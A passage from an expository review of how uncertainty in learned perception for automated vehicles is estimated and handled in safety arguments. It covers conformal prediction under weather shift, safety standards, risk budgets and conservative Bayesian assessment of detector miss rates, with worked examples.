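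Wizgall and colleagues compared 17 methods on 13 datasets. Most methods tracked the variance of the plausible functions better than the full epistemic uncertainty, because they missed the predictor's bias. Two methods based on Gaussian processes, a family of models whose uncertainty typically grows with distance from the training examples, came closest to the correct values. The datasets were tables of numbers with artificial outcomes, so the ranking may not carry over to camera images. The failure to capture bias probably does carry over, since it is the same failure as when the two members both give 0.99 for the kangaroo. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) also adds a bias term, in response to the demand for an outside check. Calculating such a term requires knowing the truth from a source other than the network.

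### Replies from the defenders

The split between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty can be useful even if its numbers are inaccurate. In active learning, a program chooses which images people should label next. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that choosing by mutual information gave better results than choosing by total entropy, although in the cases they studied, total entropy was the better estimate of the long-run reduction in uncertainty. They suggest that mutual information is a reasonable guide to how much the next few labels will reduce uncertainty about the model's weights. That may be enough for an engineer deciding which recordings to label first.

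Another reply is that the formula is at fault, not the distinction. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains one part of a network to estimate epistemic uncertainty by predicting reducible errors, and another to estimate aleatoric uncertainty by predicting persistent ambiguity in the labels. Across five benchmarks, this greatly reduced the correlation between the two estimates without making the predictions worse. The aleatoric estimates followed the ambiguity in the human labels, and the epistemic ones responded more to errors and to the amount of data. *HybridFlow* (2025) also reports that its method had the lowest or nearly the lowest correlation of the three it compared on three datasets with numerical outcomes.

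A low correlation is weak evidence on its own, because random numbers would also be uncorrelated with the aleatoric estimate. The link to human ambiguity and prediction error is better evidence. But a part trained to predict errors learns from recorded errors, and no errors have been recorded for objects that nobody has thought of.

Mucsányi and colleagues combined two unrelated methods and obtained a rank correlation of only 0.15 between the two measures. They measured ambiguity by an ordinary network's entropy, and unfamiliarity by how far an image lies from the training images in the network's internal representation. This distance was the best of their methods at recognising corrupted photographs, but it was also the only one they had trained to do so, on corruptions of the same severity, and its advantage disappeared at the next level of severity. It would still be sensible for a car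 to use both measures and treat a prediction as unreliable if either is high, even if neither measure should be called "epistemic".

### Fog, night and objects without a box

Uncertainty estimates used in driving need to keep working when conditions change. Mucsányi and colleagues made their test photographs progressively worse, until the networks classified fewer than a quarter of them correctly. On ImageNet, nearly all the methods stayed about as good at assigning higher uncertainty to wrong answers than to right ones. On the smaller dataset, this ability declined along with accuracy. They suggest that the great variety of ImageNet's training images may explain the difference. The ImageNet result is encouraging for perception systems trained on very large and varied collections, but the networks only had to give each photograph a single label.

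*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) examines how well detectors perform, and whether their confidence scores remain reliable, in conditions absent from their training data. It trains them only on clear daytime driving scenes and tests them in fog, rain, snow and darkness, so any loss of performance comes from the change in conditions. This design could show whether confidence falls as fast as performance, which matters more for safety than the drop in performance alone.

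There is some evidence that engineers can partly correct the scores. In a well-calibrated detector, about 80% of the detections given a confidence of 0.8 are real objects, and likewise for other scores. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews work by Kuzucu and colleagues in which a simple adjustment of the scores reduced the calibration error on artificially foggy street scenes from 18.5 to 10.0. More than half the error remained, and the method reused confidence thresholds from the original conditions with no guarantee that they would hold in fog.

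False negatives are a harder problem. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a score. If it misses a pedestrian completely, there is no box for which to calculate entropy or mutual information. The review notes this limit for one method with statistical guarantees, which covers only detected objects. A network that labels every pixel partly avoids the problem, because the pedestrian's pixels still have probabilities even when the most probable label is "road". With a detector, engineers can lower the confidence threshold to keep low-scoring boxes that it would normally discard, but this produces more false alarms, so they have to decide how low to set it.

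### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction offers a way to set such thresholds with a guarantee, and it does not require the network's probabilities to be right. Suppose engineers want a classifier to give a set of labels that contains the correct one 90% of the time:

1. They collect 99 labelled images that the network did not use in training. These are the calibration images.
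2. For each image, they calculate a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A high score means a bad prediction.
3. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For a new image, they include every label whose score would be 0.7 or less, meaning every label with a probability of at least 0.3.

If the network gives 0.55 to "pedestrian", 0.35 to "cyclist" and 0.10 to "empty road", the set contains the pedestrian and the cyclist.

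If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks. The probability that it is among the 90 smallest is therefore 90%, and in that case the set contains the correct label. The argument requires the 100 images to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally probable. The guarantee holds regardless of how good the network is, although a bad network produces larger sets.

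The set does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty, since "pedestrian or cyclist" could result from a blurred image or from an unfamiliar vehicle. The 90% is also an average over all images. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish this marginal coverage from conditional coverage, which would hold for each particular input $x$:

$$P(Y \in C(X)) \ge 0.9 \qquad \text{as opposed to} \qquad P(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x) \ge 0.9$$

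Here $C(X)$ is the set of labels for image $X$, and $Y$ is the correct label. Suppose 90% of the images show clear weather, and the set contains the correct label for 98% of those. If it does so for only 18% of the foggy images, the overall figure is still

$$0.9 \times 0.98 + 0.1 \times 0.18 = 0.90$$

The guarantee holds, and on a foggy morning the set is wrong more than four times out of five.

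A variant called conformal risk control can deal with missed objects. Engineers choose the confidence threshold so that the expected share of real objects that the detector misses stays below a target $\alpha$. If $\hat R$ is the average share missed in $n$ calibration images, the rule is

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss for one image, here 1. The second term allows for the worst possible result on the next image. With 999 calibration images and a target of 5%, the engineers lower the threshold until the detector misses at most 4.9% of the objects in those images. This bounds false negatives directly, which mutual information cannot do. The engineers must still have labelled every object in the calibration images, including the ones that the detector overlooks.

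### When the weather changes

The counting argument fails when a car drives into fog, because the new images are no longer exchangeable with the calibration images. The weather persists for minutes, as *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* points out, and it may have been rare during calibration.

In this case, the paper's limit on the expected loss rises from $\alpha$ to $\alpha$ plus $B$ times a sum of total variation distances between the calibration and test conditions. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. If 10% of the calibration images show fog and all of the new ones do, the probabilities of fog differ by 0.9. A guaranteed limit of 5% missed objects then becomes a useless limit of at least about 95%.

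Engineers can put an upper limit on the average loss in fog because the calibration data included fog. If the average loss over all conditions is at most 5% and fog makes up a tenth of the images, the average loss in fog cannot exceed 50%. That limit is still far too high for a car. Engineers have no such limit for weather that never appeared in the calibration images.

They could instead calibrate separately for each kind of weather. This restores the guarantee if the car can recognise the weather and if the foggy calibration images resemble the fog it will drive through. Under the rule above, a target of 1% requires at least 99 foggy images, even if the detector finds every object in them, and 0.1% requires 999. A thousand frames from one foggy drive would not be enough, because they resemble one another far more than they resemble frames from another foggy drive.

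*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* describes a method that controls the loss within groups. On medical images, it reached a recall (the share of what is actually present that the network finds) of 0.906, against a target of 0.9. But this method also assumes exchangeability, and according to the paper, nobody had applied either this method or the methods for shifting conditions to a detector's confidence threshold in changing weather.

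## How should a safety argument for learned perception treat what is not known?

Conformal prediction and a network's own uncertainty estimates are both unreliable in conditions unlike those their data came from. So the people who decide whether a car may drive on public roads have to reason about conditions for which they have no measurements. They do this in a safety argument, a structured case, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

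*Safe AI* (2022) describes a safety case as a chain of arguments that links safety claims to evidence. For a car's object detector, the claim might be that it misses at most one object in 1,000 on motorways. The evidence might be a test in which it missed 2 of 4,000 objects. The argument also needs assumptions, for example that the test drives resemble the drives the car will make, that the people who labelled the objects found them all, and that nobody has changed the software since the test.

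*Complexity, uncertainty and the Safety of ML* identifies three places where knowledge can be lacking: the safety requirements, the performance of the learned model and the safety argument itself. In the example, the limit of one in 1,000 might be wrong, the detector's true miss rate might be higher than the test suggests, or the test might not support a claim about motorways. A bigger test on the same roads would reduce only the uncertainty about the miss rate.

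### What the standards require

ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in cars, is a poor fit for a detector. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) object in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* that it relies on engineers fixing every error they identify, although intensive testing of a perception system will always find another missed detection. Their paper describes the methods behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. At Level 3, the driver may look away from the road but must take over on request.

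ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, deals with such performance limits. Gansch and Adee, citing its 2019 forerunner, say it addresses lack of knowledge by sufficiently reducing unknown unsafe scenarios. Under the 2022 edition, engineers improve the system repeatedly, and continue after release by monitoring it in the field. For Level 3 and above, the standard suggests breaking down a risk limit for the whole vehicle into performance that engineers can verify for each component. Werling and colleagues find it vague about how to do this. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles*, agree that the standard gives little quantitative guidance, and report an earlier criticism that it uses conditional probabilities incorrectly.

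ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to artificial intelligence and shifts the focus from code to the data and tools that produce a model. According to Werling and colleagues, it assumes somebody has already worked out the target for each component, so it leaves the same gap.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, focuses on the safety argument. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) gives the standard's definition of a valid argument as one in which evidence supports every claim and factual, objective data support the evidence. By that definition, a test without fog cannot support a claim that includes fog. But engineers with good data for clear weather must still decide how to compare the data with the limit.

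### Where a limit comes from

The limit is itself the result of a calculation. Yu and colleagues start from an acceptable rate of harm and work backwards to the errors that a perception system may make. For one kind of error, their formula is

$$\lambda = p_{PL} \times p_{E|PL} \times p_{C|E} \times p_{S|C}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the rate of harm and $p_{PL}$ is how often the error, such as a missed object, occurs. The other factors are the probabilities that the error happens in a scenario where it can cause harm, that nobody can then control the situation, and that the result is an injury of the given severity. To find the dangerous scenarios, Yu and colleagues add perception errors to simulated traffic and note which scenarios end in a collision. They then estimate how common those scenarios are from aerial recordings of congested Chinese highways.

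Suppose engineers allow missed objects to cause $10^{-7}$ severe injuries per hour, and the three conditional probabilities are 0.01, 0.5 and 0.1. The system may then miss

$$\frac{10^{-7}}{0.01 \times 0.5 \times 0.1} = 2 \times 10^{-4}$$

objects per hour, or one every 5,000 hours. If the engineers don't know whether 1% or 2% of misses happen in a dangerous scenario, they also don't know whether the limit should be one miss in 5,000 hours or one in 10,000. The starting point is uncertain too. Yu and colleagues quote two figures for human drivers, about $6.8 \times 10^{-7}$ accidents per hour from American data and $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$ from German motorways, and these differ by a factor of 4.5.

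Yu and colleagues add up the risks from different performance limits as if no two ever occurred together, which they consider cautious. The sum cannot understate the chance that at least one limit occurs, but it can understate the harm when two together are worse than either alone. In an example from Werling and colleagues, rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and also makes the road slippery, so late detections tend to coincide with long braking distances.

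### Two misses in 4,000 objects

Suppose the engineers have settled on a limit of one missed object in 1,000, and the detector has missed 2 of 4,000. With a flat prior, they get these results:

| Figure | Value | Within the limit of 0.001? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of objects missed in the test | 0.0005 | Yes |
| Average of the engineers' beliefs about the miss rate | 0.00075 | Yes |
| 95% upper bound on the miss rate | 0.0016 | No |

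The average and the bound come from the same curve, which gives a 76% probability that the true rate is within the limit. The detector passes if the rule applies to the average and fails if it requires 95% confidence.

More testing might settle the matter, since about 2,300 more objects without a miss would bring the upper bound down to the limit. But if the true miss rate is 0.0005, the detector has about a one in three chance of detecting them all. A third miss would raise the total number of objects needed to about 7,750.

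Neither the average nor the bound covers conditions absent from the test. Suppose none of the 4,000 objects appeared in dense fog, but 2% of the objects on real roads will, and the detector misses 10% of those. The overall miss rate is then

$$0.98 \times 0.00075 + 0.02 \times 0.1 \approx 0.0027$$

This is almost three times the limit. More tests in clear weather would not reveal the problem and might make the engineers more confident in the wrong number.

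### All the uncertainty in one expected risk

Werling and colleagues combine chance and lack of knowledge in a single estimate of expected harm. They call the distinction between the two helpful but "not crucial", because probability theory can carry both through to the result. For each component they use the average failure probability under a flat prior. For 2 misses in 4,000, that average is 0.00075, which passes. Howard's argument that a single event should have a single probability supports this choice, since the risk to a pedestrian who steps in front of the car is the same however much of that probability comes from lack of knowledge.

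Werling and colleagues multiply the system's expected rate of injuries by a safety factor greater than 1 before comparing it with the rate for human drivers. With a factor of 2, the detector in the example would fail, since twice 0.00075 is 0.0015, which is above the limit. A safety factor can therefore be as strict as a confidence bound, although a fixed factor does not shrink as the evidence improves.

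Working with averages also makes redundancy easy to include. In one of their examples, a car brakes if at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters the sensors missed 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians, so their average failure probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If they fail independently, the probability that at least two of them fail is

$$p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5}$$

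A test of the whole system would need about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate.

Another of their examples shows why they need to reduce the number of trials. A stationary vehicle partly blocks the lane about once in 50 hours of driving, and a collision would be fatal 10% of the time. To keep deaths in this scenario below $10^{-9}$ per hour, the system may fail to react in at most 5 of every 10 million encounters. Testing this directly would take two million trials, which nobody can stage on a test track. With three independent sensors, about 2,450 trials without a miss by any of them would be enough.

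For the blocked lane, the paper repeats the counts of 0, 1 and 2 misses in 1,000 trials but mistakenly prints the three averages ten times too small. With the printed values, the three sensors together would meet the requirement, but with the correct ones they fail about 22 times too often. The example's final result still shows the risk, because a simulation of the full scenario gives severe injuries at about seven times the rate allowed for the entire system. The example's remedy is to limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane. Werling and colleagues warn that they simplified the numbers in all their examples, so none of these figures describes BMW's actual system.

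The saving holds only if the sensors fail independently, which is hard to demonstrate. If some circumstance made two sensors fail together in one encounter out of 10,000, that would be 200 times the allowed rate for the blocked lane. Even so, 2,450 trials would have a 78% chance of showing no such failure. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that radar and lidar can both struggle to separate a stationary object from its background. They estimate each sensor's performance separately for each scenario, which removes some of the dependence, but only where somebody has identified the cause.

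An expected risk can include fog if someone thinks of it, but without observations in fog, the verdict depends entirely on the engineers' prior. Suppose one object in 1,000 will appear in fog and the engineers have no fog data. With a flat prior, the average miss rate in fog is one half, which raises the overall average to 0.00125, and the detector fails. If the engineers instead expect a miss rate of 5% in fog, the overall average is 0.0008 and the detector passes.

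The prior can also decide whether the detector passes in clear weather. If earlier detectors missed about 3% of objects, and the engineers give that experience the weight of 100 test objects, the same 2 misses in 4,000 lead to an average miss rate of 5/4,100, or 0.0012. The detector now fails.

### The most sceptical prior that the evidence allows

Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to remove dependence on a chosen prior. Strigini, Zhao and colleagues applied it to road tests in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). They argue that a complete prior adds assumptions nobody can justify, and that these assumptions strongly affect the conclusions when a test produces few or no failures. In their follow-up, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), the assessor states only partial knowledge, such as 90% confidence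 that the system meets a target. The method then searches all the priors that fit this statement for the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test.

A theorem by Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, makes it possible to apply the method to the 2 misses in 4,000:

1. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident before the test that the miss rate is at most 1 in 2,000. She is also certain that it is at least 1 in 10,000, because no detector of this kind has ever been better.
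2. The most sceptical prior puts the whole 90% on the acceptable rate that makes the test result least likely. This is 1 in 10,000, at which the probability of exactly 2 misses is 5.4%.
3. It puts the other 10% on the unacceptable rate that makes the result most likely. This is just above 1 in 1,000, where the probability is 14.6%.
4. Bayes' theorem then gives her remaining confidence that the miss rate is within the limit:

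$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.054}{0.9 \times 0.054 + 0.1 \times 0.146} \approx 0.77$$

Her confidence has fallen from 90% to 77%, so the detector fails a rule that requires 95%.

The method can be less strict than a flat prior. If the detector had missed nothing, this assessor would have reached 95% confidence after about 1,500 objects, while an engineer with a flat prior would have needed about 3,000. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that the method could reduce road testing to a feasible amount when assessors already have good reasons for confidence. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) notes that the results approach those of ordinary Bayesian inference as the assessor specifies more of the prior.

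The weakness of this argument is that it depends on the lowest miss rate the assessor considers possible. If she allows for a detector that misses only 1 in 100,000 objects, her confidence after the test drops from 77% to under 5%. If she allows for a perfect one, it drops to zero. This happens because the sceptical prior puts all her initial confidence on a detector so good that it would hardly ever miss 2 objects in 4,000, so the test result counts strongly against it. Allowing for an excellent detector therefore leaves her less confident in an ordinary one. Salako and Muhammad suggest several kinds of evidence for a lower limit on the miss rate, including benchmarks on which the best pedestrian detectors still made errors, and recommend checking how much the conclusion depends on the limit chosen.

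The level of detail in the test records can also matter. Salako and Muhammad consider an assessor who sets a lower limit only on the total error rate, and learns whether each failure was a false positive or a false negative. After a single failure her confidence drops to zero, and no number of later successes can restore it. This happens because, under the sceptical prior, a good system may only ever make the other kind of error. If the records show only that a failure occurred, her confidence can recover, and Salako and Muhammad warn that such coarse records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. But a rule that no system can satisfy after one mistake is also of little use to a regulator. If she sets a separate lower limit for each kind of error, a finite number of further successes can restore her confidence.

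A Bayesian might object that this prior doesn't represent anyone's actual beliefs, because the method chooses it after seeing the data. Salako and Muhammad agree that an assessor could not have picked it beforehand. They reply that someone with the same evidence could have held those beliefs, and that her doubts would then be justified. That is a good reason to report the 77%, but a weaker reason to let it override the results from every less extreme prior.

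The method is cautious about the prior, but it does not account for changes in conditions, such as the arrival of fog. Salako and Muhammad assume that the observations are independent and come from a fixed set of conditions, for example dry city streets in daylight, at signalised junctions and within a narrow range of speeds. They concede that independence is only approximate, since successive decisions by one car are often related.

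### Doubts raised and answered

Some safety specialists would rather keep lack of knowledge out of the number and deal with it in words. In this approach, which *Safe AI* calls eliminative induction, confidence grows as engineers remove reasons to doubt the claim. For the detector, the list of doubts might begin like this:

| Doubt | Evidence that could remove it |
|---|---|
| The 4,000 objects include none in fog | A test in fog, or proof that the car will not drive in fog |
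| The people who labelled the recordings overlooked some objects | A second team labels a sample without seeing the first labels |
| Most of the objects come from a few drives | A count of separate drives, and results for each |
| The tested software differs from the released software | A repeat of the test with the released version |

Reviewers can see from the list that the fog data is missing, which they could not tell from the 0.00075 alone. A probability for "the labels are reliable" would also be a guess, whereas engineers can label the data a second time.

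The approach has no obvious stopping point. *Safe AI* mentions a Baconian measure of confidence, which reflects how many of the known doubts engineers have removed. Even after they remove three out of four, the miss rate might be nearly three times the limit if the remaining doubt is fog. Engineers could also improve their score by listing doubts that are easy to answer. Someone still has to decide whether 2 misses in 4,000 are few enough, which requires a number.

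Many authors combine verbal argument with numbers. Assurance 2.0, a recent approach to safety arguments, requires explicit treatment of defeaters (reasons a claim might be false), and Salako and Muhammad note that it also treats evidence probabilistically. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) studies how uncertainty affects confidence in the argument and relates it partly to the complexity of the models. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) proposes a framework for combining four categories of evidence in one safety case.

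Other approaches calculate the confidence itself. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) builds a Bayesian network whose nodes represent factors such as the suitability of the data, the robustness of the model and the coverage of the tests. The network shows which weakness in the evidence matters most, if the probabilities are reasonable. Engineers can check a miss rate by counting misses, but they have no similar count for checking a probability of 0.9 that the test coverage is adequate.

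### Driving where less is unknown

Engineers can also change what the car does, so that less depends on what they don't know. Gansch and Adee distinguish four ways to cope with uncertainty. Prevention avoids it, for example by restricting where the car may drive. Removal reduces it through analysis during design or observation after release. Tolerance lets the car operate safely despite it, for example by using several different sensors. Forecasting estimates how much remains, so that someone can decide whether to release the car. The expected risk and the conservative bound are both forecasts, so they make the car safer only if someone acts on them.

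Gansch and Adee would prioritize prevention, because uncertainty that engineers avoid needs no further measures. Werling and colleagues describe a traffic-jam system that does not operate in rain or at construction sites and hands control to the driver before the car leaves the motorway. If the driver does not take over in time, the car stops in its lane.

A similar restriction would exclude most of the fog in the example, where 2% of objects appear in fog and the detector misses 10% of them. If the car always recognised fog and switched off automated driving, the average miss rate would return to 0.00075. The recognition doesn't have to be perfect. If the car failed to recognise the fog for 5% of the objects in it, the average would be about 0.00085, still within the limit. At 15%, it would be about 0.00105, which is over the limit.

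Restriction works only for conditions that engineers can name and a car can detect, so it offers little protection against a kangaroo on a clear day. It also makes the system less useful. Werling and colleagues point out that if human drivers are the standard, restriction may also make the limit stricter, because humans may have fewer accidents in the easy conditions that remain.

Sensors of different kinds might help with objects that nobody foresaw. Gansch and Adee think that a car on open roads needs to tolerate the unforeseen, though they doubt how well backups do this. Their doubts may be too strong for simple equipment. A radar that triggers the brakes for any large echo ahead doesn't need training on kangaroos to brake for one. However, in the blocked-lane example of Werling and colleagues, the radar, lidar and camera each feed a neural network, so all three networks might have gaps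 in their training. They train the networks on separate datasets to make simultaneous failures less likely, but separate datasets can still lack the same rare object.

Burton argues that no safety argument can be perfect at design time, so engineers have to monitor the system after release to find weaknesses in the trained system and mistaken assumptions about its surroundings. According to Werling and colleagues, the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires such monitoring. In their example, a team works around the clock to examine every emergency stop in the fleet and can switch the system off on a stretch of road where unexpected incidents cluster.

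Emergency stops are easy to record, but a missed object, such as a pedestrian, goes unrecorded unless another sensor or a person notices it. If a safety monitor makes the car brake and nothing happens, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking to judge whether it was necessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how to do this from recorded data, and warn that the answer depends on the simulation.

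Monitoring also exposes the public to risk while the engineers learn. If the true miss rate were 0.002, twice the limit, the fleet would miss about 20 of its first 10,000 objects, compared with about 10 at the limit. After 20 misses, the engineers would have reasonable grounds to suspect that the rate was above the limit, provided they had found the misses.

### Where the answers conflict

Any way of calculating the risk can be combined with restrictions, diverse sensors, monitoring and a list of doubts. Werling and colleagues, for example, put all quantified uncertainty into one expected risk, but they also write a safety argument and monitor the fleet for scenarios they may have overlooked. The conflict is over how to judge the detector that missed 2 of 4,000 objects.

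If 100 manufacturers each had a different detector with the same test record, and the flat prior described such detectors correctly, about 24 of the detectors would miss more than one object in 1,000. A rule based on the average would approve all 100, and the public would face an average miss rate of 0.00075, within the limit. A rule that requires 95% confidence would reject all 100, including the 76 that are good enough.

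The right rule depends on the purpose of the limit. Werling and colleagues want the system to reduce risk on average compared with human drivers, so an average is the natural check. A regulator who promises that each approved system meets the limit needs a confidence bound, because a passenger in one of the 24 bad cars is no safer because the other 76 are good. More data narrows the gap between the two rules, but for rare failures the data may not exist before release.

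The conflict is less severe if approval can be gradual. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues on "confidence bootstrapping", in which a manufacturer releases vehicles in stages. Conservative Bayesian inference gives a lower bound on the probability that the next stage will pass without a failure, and each stage that does so supports a somewhat larger next stage. This limits the number of people at risk while the evidence is weakest. The method still requires conditions in the next stage to resemble those in the last, so a fleet expanding from a dry region to a foggy one would need new evidence first.
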